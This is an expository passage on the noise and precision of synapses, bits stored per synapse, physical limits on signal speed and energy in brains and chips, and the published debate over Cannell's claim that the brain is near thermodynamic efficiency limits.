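Failures are only part of the noise in synaptic transmission. *Neurotransmitter content heterogeneity within an interneuron class shapes inhibitory transmission* reports that transmission failed 16 percent of the time on average across 38 connected pairs of cells in the cerebellum. When the researchers left out the failures, the remaining responses varied about as widely as the full set.

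### How often synapses fail

Researchers measure a synapse's release probability by triggering a series of spikes and counting how many cause the synapse to release transmitter. *Optical Quantal Analysis* recommends about 20 to 25 trials per synapse. With 25 trials, the estimate for a synapse with a true release probability of 0.2 has a standard error of 0.08, so measurements of single synapses are rough.

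Dürst and colleagues gave single neurons in cultured slices of rat hippocampus a protein that lights up when it binds glutamate, then triggered one spike at a time and watched the boutons for flashes. With 1 millimolar calcium in the surrounding fluid, which is close to the level in a living brain, the release probability of 27 boutons averaged 0.26. With 4 millimolar, it rose to 0.87 in the same boutons, and the flashes became twice as bright because several vesicles often fused at once. With 2 millimolar, release probability ranged from 0.17 to 0.99. Neighbouring boutons on an axon failed independently, which suggests that the failures arose in the boutons rather than from spikes dying out on the way.

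*Biophysical properties of presynaptic short-term plasticity in hippocampal neurons* reports other estimates of release probability for hippocampal neurons, from about 0.2 to 0.7. Experiments in slices probably make synapses look too reliable. If a spike releases many of the available vesicles, the next spike should produce a weaker response. In *The low synaptic release probability in vivo*, Borst (2010) points out that responses depend much less on recent spikes in living animals than in slices, and infers that release probability is much lower in living animals. Possible reasons include less calcium outside the cells, more background activity and more mature synapses.

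According to *A two-compartment model of synaptic computation and plasticity*, researchers have rarely measured single synapses in living animals because the methods need a clear view of the synapse and very sensitive fluorescent probes. It is easier to measure a whole connection, meaning all the synapses from one neuron to another. A connection fails only when all of its synapses fail. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* reports about 2 to 4 synapses per connection between pyramidal cells in the upper cortex.

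Pala and Petersen (2015), in *In Vivo Measurement of Cell-Type-Specific Synaptic Connectivity and Synaptic Transmission*, used light to trigger spikes in single excitatory neurons of anaesthetised mice and recorded from nearby inhibitory neurons. Connections to parvalbumin cells, many of which are fast-spiking, failed 27 percent of the time, while those to somatostatin cells, another inhibitory type, failed 68 percent. If every connection had three independent and equally reliable synapses, these rates would imply release probabilities of 0.35 and 0.12 per synapse.

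The less reliable connections, those onto somatostatin cells, grow much stronger during a burst. When the excitatory neuron fired five spikes at 50 hertz, the fifth response in somatostatin cells averaged nine times the first, while in parvalbumin cells it was no larger than the first.

*Single synaptic inputs drive high-precision action potentials* (Jouhanneau, Kremkow and Poulet, 2018) reports that, in the living mouse cortex, a spike in a pyramidal cell caused an average of 0.17 extra spikes in each connected parvalbumin cell. The timing of these extra spikes varied by only about 1 millisecond, so spike timing can remain precise across a synapse.

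The same spike caused almost no extra spikes in connected pyramidal cells. It raised their voltage by 0.3 millivolts on average, but they were about 19 millivolts below threshold even during active periods. If inputs simply add up, about 60 would have to arrive together to make such a cell fire, so the failure of one makes little difference.

### How many strengths a synapse can store

A synapse can be unreliable and still have a precise strength, just as a coin can be accurately weighted to land heads 20 percent of the time even though each toss is unpredictable. Precision can therefore mean either how reliable one transmission is or how many different strengths a synapse can hold. The figure of 4.7 bits refers to the number of strengths.

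Most excitatory synapses sit on spines, small knobs on the dendrite. A spine with a larger head tends to have more receptors and to face more vesicles, so researchers use head volume as a proxy for synaptic strength. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) used electron microscope images to reconstruct a block of rat hippocampus measuring 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres. In this block and in tissue from two other rats, they found 17 pairs of spines in which the same axon contacted both spines on the same dendrite.

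When an axon forms two synapses on the same dendrite, both have received the same spikes, and the receiving cell has responded in the same way around both. If this history determines strength, the two should be equally strong, and any difference between them shows how imprecisely the brain sets it. The spine heads in these pairs were nearly the same size. Their median coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.083, and small spines matched as closely as large ones. The median was 0.39 for spines that shared an axon but sat on different dendrites, and their sizes matched no better than those of random pairs.

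To convert this into a number of levels, Bartol and colleagues assumed that spine volumes at each level vary by 8.3 percent around that level's average. They spaced the levels so that one could correctly identify a spine's level from its volume 69 percent of the time, a common threshold in studies of perception. Each level is then about 17 percent larger than the one below it. The volumes spanned a factor of 60, so the number of levels is log 60 / log 1.17, or about 26, and log₂ 26 is 4.7 bits. This threshold is lenient, because it allows errors for almost a third of the spines. By the same formula, a threshold of 95 percent gives about 15 levels, or 3.9 bits.

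Such close matches are surprising because the signals that change a synapse are noisy too. The calcium that triggers the changes enters partly through NMDA receptors, and a spine has only 2 to 20 of them. Bartol and colleagues propose that synapses average over many spikes before they change size. If release is the only source of noise, n spikes with release probability p give a coefficient of variation of √((1 − p)/(n·p)). To reach 0.083, a synapse with a release probability of 0.2 needs 581 spikes, which takes almost 10 minutes at one spike per second. Averaging for this long is plausible because CaMKII, an enzyme in spines, adds up calcium signals over minutes to hours.

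Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, analysed the same block differently. Its ten pairs had a median coefficient of variation of 0.12. The researchers sorted all 288 complete spine heads by volume and started a new bin whenever a head differed from the smallest one in the current bin by more than this amount, which produced 24 bins. If every bin were equally full, a spine's size would carry log₂ 24, or 4.59 bits. Some sizes were more common than others, which lowers the figure to 4.1 bits.

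The count stayed close to 26 even though the measured precision was lower, because the full set of spines covers a wider range of volumes, the largest being 163 times the smallest. The new method also depends less on extreme values. When Samavat and colleagues added one very large spine from an earlier study, the old method gave 39 levels and the new one gave 25. Ten pairs are a small sample, and the count of 24 has a standard error of 5.4.

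The number of levels also differs between regions and changes with activity. *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation* (Samavat, 2022) reports that synapses in another part of the hippocampus reached 10 levels, or about 3 bits, within 30 minutes of stimulation that strengthens them.

Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, found lower figures. They collected published data on spine sizes in several mammals, including mice, monkeys and humans, and estimated 1.9 to 3.4 bits per spine, or 4 to 10 levels. For volumes in the rat hippocampus, they found 2.7 to 2.8 bits. They fitted smooth curves to the data and calculated the information as H = −∫ρ(x) log₂[ρ(x)Δx] dx, where ρ(x) is the distribution of sizes and Δx is the size of the random fluctuations. A larger Δx makes similar sizes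 harder to distinguish and lowers H.

Most of the disagreement comes from Δx. Karbowski and Urban calculated it from expected fluctuations in actin, the protein that forms a spine's internal skeleton, rather than measuring it from pairs of spines. Their formula is Δx = 0.226·V^(5/6), where V is the average spine volume in cubic micrometres. The spines that Samavat and colleagues analysed have an average volume of 0.031, so Δx is 0.0125, or 40 percent of the average. That is three to five times the variation between paired spines. If spines fluctuated that much independently, small paired spines could hardly match as closely as they do. The pairs are therefore better evidence for the rat hippocampus, but Karbowski and Urban cover far more species and regions.

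| Study | Tissue | Variation in spine volume | Levels | Bits per synapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartol and colleagues | rat hippocampus, 17 pairs | 8.3%, measured | 26 | 4.7 |
| Samavat and colleagues | rat hippocampus, 10 pairs and 288 spines | 12%, measured | 24 | 4.1–4.6 |
| Karbowski and Urban | several regions in several mammals | about 40% for rat hippocampus, calculated | 4–10 | 1.9–3.4 |

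### From spine size to memory

All these estimates are based on size, which may predict strength only roughly. Rais and Wiegert (2026), in *Functional synaptic connectivity shapes spine stability in the hippocampus*, stimulated neurons in one half of the hippocampus in awake mice and recorded calcium signals from spines in the other half, every four days for 16 days. Among the 175 spines that responded, volume correlated with response size at 0.27, so it accounted for only about 7 percent of the variation. Calcium signals measure strength indirectly, so the true correlation between volume and strength may be higher. Most of the spines responded in only one session, but the share of responding spines on each dendrite stayed about the same.

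Direct measurements of release probability also suggest less precision. Bartol and colleagues cite an experiment in the neocortex in which the release probabilities of synapses between the same two cells were similar but still varied about ten times as much as the volumes of paired spines.

A network's memory also depends on more than how many levels each synapse has. The Willshaw model, a simple memory network with on-or-off synapses, can recall at most about 0.69 bits per synapse. Barrett and van Rossum (2008), in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, calculated that with realistic numbers of synapses per neuron, synapses with a limited number of levels can store about as much as synapses with continuously variable strength.

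In *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia*, Knoblauch, Körner and colleagues (2014) modelled networks that grow and remove synapses. These networks stored much more information per synapse than networks that only changed the strengths of existing synapses, because the choice of which neurons to connect also holds information. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* finds that synapses in a model network can jointly hold information beyond what each holds alone.

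Olin-Ammentorp's estimate of 59 to 590 terabytes for the whole brain therefore measures how many states the synapses could be in, not how much a person can remember. Karbowski and Urban's figures would lower it by 28 to 60 percent.

### Von Neumann on precision and long calculations

In *The Computer and the Brain*, von Neumann asked what a system with such imprecise parts could compute. He estimated that firing rates convey the intensity of a stimulus to two or three decimal digits, while the computers of his day worked with ten or twelve. Hardly anyone needs an answer that exact, but the extra digits were useful because long calculations magnify small errors. For example, if 1.00 and 0.98 each have an independent error of 1 percent, their difference of 0.02 has an error of about 70 percent.

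If each step of a calculation increases the relative error by a tenth, an initial error of 1 percent grows to 100 percent after 48 steps. For a 32-bit number, with an initial error of 1 part in 4.3 billion, this takes more than 230 steps. In Nautilus, Luo likewise explains that computers need high precision at each step because they work mostly in series.

Von Neumann concluded that the brain must use short chains of arithmetic and represent quantities statistically, so that no single pulse matters much. If a neuron signals the number 100 with 100 pulses and one goes missing, the error is 1 percent. A computer can write 100 with seven binary digits, but an error in the first digit turns it into 36. The statistical code is more robust, but it needs many more pulses.

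His argument applies to calculations that pass an inexact quantity from step to step. Long chains of yes-or-no decisions can stay accurate, because a neuron that either fires or stays silent can remove small errors at each step, as a logic gate does. A person with pencil and paper can multiply two ten-digit numbers exactly, although no neuron represents anything to ten digits. Feedback also keeps errors small, as when people reaching for a cup watch their hand and correct its path.

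### Averaging over many synapses

Averaging across synapses improves precision, just as averaging across neurons does. If one spike arrives at each of n synapses, and each synapse releases transmitter independently with probability p, the average number of releases is n·p and the standard deviation is √(n·p·(1 − p)). With a release probability of 0.2, 100 synapses give 20 ± 4 releases, a relative error of 20 percent, and 10,000 synapses give 2,000 ± 40, a relative error of 2 percent.

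The calyx of Held, a giant synapse in the hearing pathway, achieves this within a single connection. A spike triggers about a third of its several hundred release sites, releasing about 200 vesicles in total. If the sites act independently, this total varies by only about 6 percent from spike to spike.

Averaging reduces error much less when synapses vary together. If the correlation between any two synapses is r, the relative error of the total is √((1 − p)/p) × √((1 − r)/n + r). As n grows, (1 − r)/n shrinks but r stays the same, so even a correlation of 0.01 removes most of the benefit of a large group.

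| Synapses | Releases if independent | Error if independent | Error with a correlation of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 ± 4 | 20% | 28% |
| 10,000 | 2,000 ± 40 | 2% | 20% |
| 1,000,000 | 200,000 ± 400 | 0.2% | 20% |

The neighbouring boutons that Dürst and colleagues recorded failed independently, but other influences affect many synapses at once, such as acetylcholine, a chemical that changes the state of whole brain regions. In the simulations of *Data-Driven Modeling of Cholinergic Modulation of Neural Microcircuits*, a high concentration of acetylcholine raised the average failure rate of excitatory connections in the neocortex from 23 to 61 percent. Even a much smaller change could exceed the random error from independent failures. If the release probability of 10,000 synapses fell from 0.20 to 0.18, they would release 200 fewer vesicles, five times the random error of 40. A circuit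 could cancel some of this shared error by comparing two groups of neurons that the change affects equally.

Even when the noise is independent across synapses, halving the error takes four times as many synapses, and each extra decimal digit of precision takes a hundred times as many. To match the precision of a 32-bit number, the brain would need about 7 × 10^19 synapses with a release probability of 0.2, at least 70,000 times as many as it has.

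An error of 2 percent is achievable but takes many cells. If each sending neuron makes three synapses with its target, 10,000 synapses require more than 3,000 neurons that all carry the same signal. With about 1,000 inputs per neuron, collecting that signal would also take about ten receiving neurons. The brain can use fewer cells by averaging over time, but this is slower. If 100 synapses each receive 100 spikes, they also have 10,000 chances to release transmitter, which takes one second at 100 spikes per second.

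## Physical limits on signals, switches and energy

Neurons are much closer to chips in energy used per operation than in speed. The newest AI chips release about 25 million times as much heat per operation as the minimum needed to erase one bit, and the brain releases a similar amount for each spike that reaches a synapse.

### What physics forbids

No signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, which covers 300,000 kilometres per second. A signal therefore takes at least d/c to travel a distance d, where c is that speed. For 10 centimetres, this is a third of a nanosecond.

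In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information releases heat. A memory cell that may hold a 0 or a 1 has two possible states, and resetting it to 0 leaves only one. By the second law of thermodynamics, the total number of possible states cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain states by absorbing heat. The minimum heat per bit is E = kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. That is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at 300 kelvin and 3.0 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature.

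Antoine Bérut, Eric Lutz and colleagues tested this in 2012. They held a microscopic bead in a laser trap with two resting positions and forced it into one of them. The more slowly they forced it, the closer the heat released came to kT ln 2. *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025) cites later tests on magnetic memory bits and on a single atom.

The Landauer limit applies only to steps that lose information. For example, an AND gate outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so nobody can work out the inputs from a 0. A reversible computer would keep enough information to run every step backwards, so it could in principle use less energy than the limit.

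In 1998, Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin published a limit on how fast a physical system can change. A system whose average energy is E above its lowest possible energy needs a time of at least h/(4E) to reach a state that is fully distinguishable from its current one, where h is Planck's constant (6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds). One joule permits 6 × 10^33 changes per second, and the Landauer energy at room temperature permits 17 trillion. The system has to contain this energy but does not have to turn it into heat.

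### Slow wires and stalled clocks

The usual figure for the speed of electronic signals, half the speed of light, applies to cables. Signals travel far more slowly in the thin wires on a chip because each wire's capacitance has to charge through the wire's own resistance, as in an axon. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives a typical capacitance of 2 picofarads per centimetre for wires in CMOS chips, the standard kind.

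A copper wire 1 millimetre long, 50 nanometres wide and 100 nanometres tall has a resistance R of 8,000 ohms if its resistivity is 4 × 10^-8 ohm-metres, a little over twice that of bulk copper. Its capacitance C is 0.2 picofarads. When the voltage at one end is switched, the other end reaches half its final voltage after about 0.4·R·C, or 0.64 nanoseconds, which is longer than a full cycle of a 2-gigahertz clock. Light would cover the same millimetre almost 200 times faster.

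A signal would take a hundred times as long to cross a wire ten times as long. Chip designers get around this by using amplifiers called repeaters to regenerate the signal at intervals, much as myelinated axons regenerate theirs. If there is a repeater every tenth of a millimetre and each adds 10 picoseconds, the signal travels at about 6 million metres per second, which is 2 percent of the speed of light but 50,000 times the speed of the fastest axons. Thicker wires in the upper layers of a chip are faster. Shrinking the wires increases the delay because, as Ho and colleagues explain, a narrower wire gains more resistance than it loses capacitance.

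Processor clock rates climbed for decades, then levelled off in the mid-2000s because chips became too hot. Slides from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, describe processor frequency as having effectively stalled at about 4 gigahertz.

A chip's power is proportional to C·V²·f, where C is the capacitance it charges each cycle, V is the voltage and f is the clock rate. Engineers used to halve a transistor's dimensions and its voltage together. This cut the energy per switch to an eighth, so four times as many transistors could run twice as fast in the same area without producing more heat. If the voltage stays the same, the energy per switch only halves, and running four times as many transistors twice as fast quadruples the heat.

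Engineers could not keep lowering the voltage because transistors leak. A transistor blocks current with an energy barrier, and some electrons always have enough thermal energy to cross it. At room temperature, each 60-millivolt reduction in the barrier increases the leak tenfold. Some researchers have reported leaks of 10 billionths of an ampere per transistor. Ho and colleagues calculate that a leak of this size would make the 80 billion transistors of an H100 waste 520 watts. Lowering the barrier by 60 millivolts would raise this to 5,200 watts.

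Faster switches would not remove this obstacle. *Design of a molecular Field Effect Transistor (mFET)* (2025) describes a hypothetical single-molecule transistor that could switch 10 trillion times per second. This is close to the Margolus–Levitin bound for the Landauer energy, although the device would use about 350 times that energy per switch. A sugar-cube-sized computer made from these transistors would release as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb every six seconds. The paper also describes running it a million times more slowly, at 10 megahertz and 10 watts. Each switch would then have to release less heat than the Landauer limit, which only reversible logic could achieve.

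### How much energy chips use

According to NVIDIA's specifications, a 100-megawatt data centre built from its Vera Rubin chips, which entered full production in 2026, performs up to 1.4 × 10^21 operations per second on 4-bit numbers. At that rate, each operation uses 71 femtojoules (millionths of a billionth of a joule), which is 25 million times the Landauer limit for one bit. An operation that turns two 4-bit numbers into one has to erase about 4 bits, so it uses about 6 million times the Landauer limit for the whole operation.

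Forethought reached a similar figure in February 2025. It assumed 10 bit erasures per 8-bit operation and estimated that chips perform 10^13 operations per joule, about 6.5 orders of magnitude below the limit.

Most of this energy does not go into the switching of transistors as such.

| Step | Energy | Multiple of the Landauer limit for one bit |
|---|---|---|
| Switching one transistor | 0.06 fJ | 21,000 |
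| 4-bit operation, whole data centre (2026) | 71 fJ | 25 million |
| 16-bit operation (2023) | 150 fJ | 52 million |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 600 fJ | 210 million |
| Reading one bit from separate memory | 5,000 fJ | 1.7 billion |

The transistor figure comes from *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence* (2026), which estimates the minimum energy for conventional transistors at about 0.01 femtojoules because they need at least 500 millivolts. That figure is within the range of 1,000 to 1 million times the Landauer limit that *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives for logic gates. The figures for 16-bit operations, sending bits and reading memory come from Ho and colleagues. Reading a single bit from memory takes more than 30 times as much energy as multiplying two 16-bit numbers. Cannell calculates that a chip that stored a brain-sized network of 10^15 bits in separate memory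 and read all of it 100 times per second would use 300 kilowatts just to read the memory. At the table's figure of 5,000 femtojoules per bit, it would use 500 kilowatts.

Ho and colleagues also estimate how far conventional chips can improve. A 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, of which about 30 switch in a typical operation, and control circuits could raise that number to 3,000. Each switch must release between 3 × 10^-20 and 10^-18 joules to be reliable. The transistors alone would permit about 1.9 × 10^16 operations per joule. Wires and leakage lower the estimate to 4.7 × 10^15, roughly 200 times what chips achieved in 2023. Even at this limit, each operation would release 74,000 times the Landauer energy for one bit. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by about 40 percent a year. At that rate, a 200-fold gain takes 16 years.

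Other estimates of the floor are higher. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts it at around 100 femtojoules per operation, but NVIDIA's 4-bit figure is already below that. A floor per operation means little unless the precision of the operation is also given.

### How large a brain or a computer can be

Signal speed also limits a system's size. If a round trip between any two points must take no longer than t, and signals travel at speed v, the system's diameter can be at most vt/2 and its volume at most (π/6)(vt/2)³. Bostrom takes t to be 10 milliseconds in his example. Light in fibre travels 1.75 million times faster than signals in the axons he considers, and because the maximum volume grows with the cube of speed, it allows a system with 5 × 10^18 times the volume.

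| Signal | Speed | Largest diameter | Largest volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical axons between cortical areas | 4–14 m/s | 2–7 cm | 4–180 millilitres |
| Fastest axons | 120 m/s | 60 cm | 0.11 m³ (110 litres) |
| Thin on-chip wires with repeaters | 6 million m/s | 30 km | 1.4 × 10^13 m³ |
| Optical fibre | 210 million m/s | 1,050 km | 6.1 × 10^17 m³ |

At the speeds measured between cortical areas, a round trip over 15 centimetres takes 21 to 75 milliseconds, so only the brain's few thickest axons meet Bostrom's condition. That condition is arbitrary, and allowing 100 milliseconds for a round trip would permit a 4-litre brain even at 4 metres per second.

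The computer in this example would also be slow compared with its own parts. A 2-gigahertz processor goes through 20 million cycles in 10 milliseconds. A computer with that clock rate has to be less than 7.5 centimetres wide for a signal to cross it and return within one cycle, even at the speed of light.

### Cannell's energy estimate and the replies

Cannell concluded in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is within about one order of magnitude of the energy limits for a computer of its size, and within a few orders of magnitude of the limits for a computer of any size. Cannell was arguing against Yudkowsky's view that evolution left the brain grossly inefficient. These limits are much stricter than kT ln 2 per operation because Cannell adds the energy needed for reliability, precision and wiring.

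A switch stores a bit behind an energy barrier, and random thermal motion can carry the switch over it. The chance of an error is about e^(−E/kT), where E is the height of the barrier. At the Landauer limit, kT ln 2, this is 50 percent, which makes the bit useless. Cannell therefore uses barriers of 0.1 to 1 electronvolt (1 eV = 1.6 × 10^-19 joules). The upper value is 56 times the Landauer limit and makes errors extremely rare.

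Precision also takes energy. A synapse represents its signal by the number of charged particles that cross the membrane, and this number varies at random. With N particles the relative variation is about 1/√N, so distinguishing 2^b levels takes about 4^b particles. For 8 bits this is 65,536, which Cannell rounds to 100,000. With that many particles per signal, the synapses of the whole brain need 0.1 to 1 watt.

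Cannell treats an axon or a metal wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long. Each tile passes a bit to the next, and the bit's energy is lost at every step. At 1 electronvolt per tile, sending a bit one millimetre takes about 100 femtojoules, or about 10 with lower voltages and error correction. A billion metres of axons and dendrites carrying 10 bits per second would use about 1 watt. Synapses and wiring together thus account for 1 to 2 of the roughly 10 watts that Cannell takes as the brain's energy supply.

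The number of particles depends heavily on the assumption of 8 bits. At the 4.7 bits that Bartol and colleagues measured for spine sizes, 4^b is about 700 particles, about a hundredth of the number for 8 bits. Cannell answers that the largest and most precise synapses dominate the total, and that artificial networks need about 8 bits per weight to learn well.

The pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil disputed all three energy requirements in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023). A reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but a machine can recover most of the barrier's energy when it erases the bit, and must lose only kT ln 2. A digital circuit could multiply two 8-bit numbers using less than 0.32 electronvolts, the energy needed to erase all 16 input bits, whereas Cannell's analog synapse needs about 6,000. Moving a bit requires no minimum energy. A hard drive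 drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and whoever stops it can recover the energy that set it in motion.

*Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), a review, reports simulations in which magnetic switches less than 100 nanometres wide reached the Landauer limit when erased slowly. *Optimal control of bit erasure in stochastic random access memory* (2026) finds that DRAM, the usual kind of computer memory, wastes the least energy and makes the fewest errors when it works very slowly. Greater reliability therefore doesn't have to produce more heat, but it may require slower operation.

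The same trade-off appears in any wire or transistor that stores charge. Charging a capacitance C abruptly to a voltage V through a resistance R turns ½CV² into heat. Raising the voltage gradually over a time t much longer than RC loses only about (RC/t)·CV², so a rise lasting 100 times RC wastes a fiftieth as much. Neither ordinary chips nor neurons save energy this way. The ions that enter a neuron during a spike lose energy, and pumps must use more energy to move them back out.

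Cannell replied in the comments that the estimate covered only conventional, irreversible computers, a class that includes the brain, and agreed that the wording should have been more consistent about this. Cannell also doubted that reversible computers would ever be practical at room temperature, because they cannot remove noise at each step without erasing information. By contrast, slides from Sandia National Laboratories (2023), a US government research centre, suggest that reversible designs could make even CMOS chips orders of magnitude more efficient than conventional logic permits.

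The reply narrows the claim considerably. A brain can be close to the best that irreversible machines can do and still be far from the limits of thermodynamics, which are the ones no future invention can get around.

### Thousands of molecules per spike

In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023), Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel offered money for technical reviews of Cannell's analysis, which he admired but felt unable to judge. In the discussion, Yudkowsky raised an objection that also applies to irreversible machines. Each spike that crosses a synapse moves about 10,000 transmitter molecules and thousands of ions, which the cells then have to pump back. Each of these movements is irreversible, so Yudkowsky could not see how the process could be within even three orders of magnitude of the limit.

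If 100,000 ions each lose about 0.1 electronvolts, one transmission dissipates 10,000 electronvolts, or 560,000 times the Landauer limit for one bit. Cannell answered that a synapse does much more than handle one bit. It stores a weight, multiplies the incoming signal by it, amplifies the result and adjusts the weight as the animal learns. An analog device needs many particles to do this with reasonable precision. Yudkowsky replied that listing these tasks does not explain why each needs so many molecules.

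Measurements of synapses support Yudkowsky on this point. A synapse with a release probability of 0.2 releases no transmitter after four out of five spikes, on average. Whether it releases transmitter after a given spike carries at most 0.72 bits of information, and the varying size of the responses adds only a little. Its strength may be precise to 4 or 5 bits, but the receiving neuron can detect that precision only by averaging over many spikes. The thousands of molecules in a vesicle therefore do not give each transmission anything close to 8 bits of precision. They may still be necessary for other reasons, such as producing a detectable current in a much larger cell.

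### The argument over wire losses

Wiring became the most technical part of the dispute. Cannell had called the energy requirement of 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre fundamental, and pointed out that it matches the measured energy use of wires on chips. The physicist Steven Byrnes argued in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023) that the match is a coincidence.

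Byrnes traces the loss to a mismatch in voltage. A transistor needs about 20·kT/q, or 500 millivolts, to switch reliably, where q is the charge of an electron. A signal in a wire only has to stand out from electrical noise, which takes about 20·√(kTfZ), or 0.7 millivolts for a frequency range f of 3 gigahertz and an impedance Z of 100 ohms. Chips use the transistor's voltage for the wires as well, because that is simplest. Energy grows with the square of the voltage, so they use about 500,000 times as much energy as the wires require.

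The ordinary formula for charging a wire, ½CV², gives 25 femtojoules per millimetre at 500 millivolts and 2 picofarads per centimetre, so it explains the measured losses without tiles. Byrnes lists several ways to avoid the high voltage, including tiny voltage converters and mechanical switches that carry many electron charges. All are hard to manufacture, and Byrnes does not expect them in commercial chips soon.

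A commenter called spxtr checked the supposed minimum against a real cable. If 1 watt enters 100 metres of a certain coaxial cable at 5 gigahertz, 94 milliwatts come out and 906 milliwatts turn into heat. Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy channel shows that the cable can then carry at most 160 billion bits per second. Dividing the lost power by this rate and by the cable's length gives about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of Cannell's lower figure.

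Another commenter read the engineering papers from which Cannell had taken the tiles. In them, Ralph Cavin, Victor Zhirnov and their co-authors used tiles to describe the densest possible chip, in which each switch has to copy its output to several neighbours. For longer wires, they used the same charging formula as Byrnes.

Cannell then called the word "fundamental" regrettable and revised the claim to one about a trade-off between energy and space. A coaxial cable saves energy by being millions of times wider than a wire on a chip, and neither a brain nor a processor has room for such cables. Cannell estimated that thin axons use about 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre and myelinated ones about 5, close to the values for metal wires. The similarity suggests a limit, but the evidence is weak because one of the two matching figures follows from the choice of a 500-millivolt transistor.

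The contest ended in July 2023. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), Gietelink Oldenziel gave $150 each to Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the estimate for CMOS chips. Cannell paid part of the prize money. The awards were for new technical arguments and did not settle who was right. Gietelink Oldenziel, who judged as a layman, became much more sceptical of Cannell's position and thought the tile model was probably invalid, but still found many of the points about design trade-offs sensible.

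### Carlsmith's upper bound

The Landauer limit can also bound how much the brain computes. Joe Carlsmith used it this way in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Dividing the brain's power of about 20 watts by 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit erased gives at most 7 × 10^21 bit erasures per second. If each operation erases at least one bit, this is also the maximum number of operations per second. With the 10 erasures per operation that Forethought assumes, the bound falls to 7 × 10^20.

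The argument's main attraction is that it requires no knowledge of how neurons work. It does assume that the brain computes irreversibly, because the bound doesn't apply to operations that erase nothing, but this assumption is safe for spikes and synapses. The bound is very loose. Spikes reach synapses 70 to 700 trillion times per second, so even if each arrival counted as 100 operations, the total would be at most 1/10,000 of the bound of 7 × 10^20. Cannell thinks the real limit is much lower, because Carlsmith leaves out the energy that wiring uses.

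An upper limit on what the brain does also does not establish the minimum that a task requires. A comment on the *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* quotes Carlsmith's warning that the most efficient way to perform a task does not have to resemble the brain's way.

### How far neurons are from each limit

| Measure | Neurons | Limit | Gap for neurons | Gap for electronics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
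| Signal speed | 4–14 m/s between cortical areas, 120 m/s in the fastest axons | 300 million m/s | 2.5 million to 75 million | 1.5 in fibre, about 50 in thin on-chip wires |
| Rate | 1,000 spikes per second in the fastest types | 17 trillion changes per second with the Landauer energy | 17 billion | about 9,000 for a 2-gigahertz clock |
| Energy | 29–290 fJ per spike arriving at a synapse | 3 × 10^-21 J per erased bit | 10 million to 100 million | 25 million for a 4-bit operation |
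| Size | a little over 1 litre | no agreed limit | 10 to 100 in radius, by Cannell's estimate | larger than a brain for the same storage |

The firing rate of neurons is below the Margolus–Levitin bound by even more than a factor of 17 billion, because the bound rises with energy and a spike uses far more than the Landauer energy. With a gap this large, the bound cannot be what limits neurons. Cannell attributes their low rate to the brain's small energy supply.

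The energy figure divides 20 watts by the number of spikes that reach synapses each second, so it also includes the energy the brain uses to stay alive. How neurons compare with chips depends on what counts as one operation. If it is one spike arriving at one synapse, the brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per joule, and NVIDIA's 14 trillion falls inside that range. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) also counts activity in dendrites and slower chemical signals, and gives the brain 50 to 5,000 trillion. On that count, the brain is 3.5 to 350 times as efficient as the chips at their peak. Multiplications on a chip are exactly defined and easy to count, but nobody has shown how many of them one synaptic event is equivalent to.

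Cannell's size estimate adds up the smallest possible synapses and wires and leaves out the machinery that keeps cells alive. A brain with a tenth of the radius and the same power would give off 100 times as much heat per unit of surface, or about 100,000 watts per square metre. Cannell calculates that it would reach about 1,180 kelvin if it could cool only by radiating heat. Liquid or air cooling can remove heat much faster. An H100 releases 700 watts from about 8 square centimetres, almost nine times as much per unit of surface as the shrunken brain, without melting.

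The sugar-cube computer made of molecular transistors also indicates how small a brain could be. It would hold about 10^18 transistors. If each of the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses needed 1,000 of them, the transistors for all the synapses would fill 0.1 to 1 cubic centimetre, at most a thousandth of the brain's volume. Nobody can build such a machine. With 2026 hardware, storing the 59 to 590 terabytes that Olin-Ammentorp attributes to the synapses takes 200 to 2,000 of NVIDIA's Rubin processors, which fill 3 to 28 racks.

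## Models and experiments on why neurons are slow and noisy

Axons can conduct faster, neurons can fire more often and synapses can fail less often than most in the brain do, but the space or energy required usually grows faster than the benefit. The brain's energy supply explains much of why neurons fire so rarely and synapses are so unreliable. A single spike takes a good part of a millisecond mainly because of how quickly channel proteins open and shut, which the energy supply does not explain.

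### The space a faster axon takes up

A myelinated axon 1 micrometre thick conducts at about 6 metres per second. To reach 100 metres per second, it would have to be about 17 times as thick, so its cross-section would be about 280 times as large.

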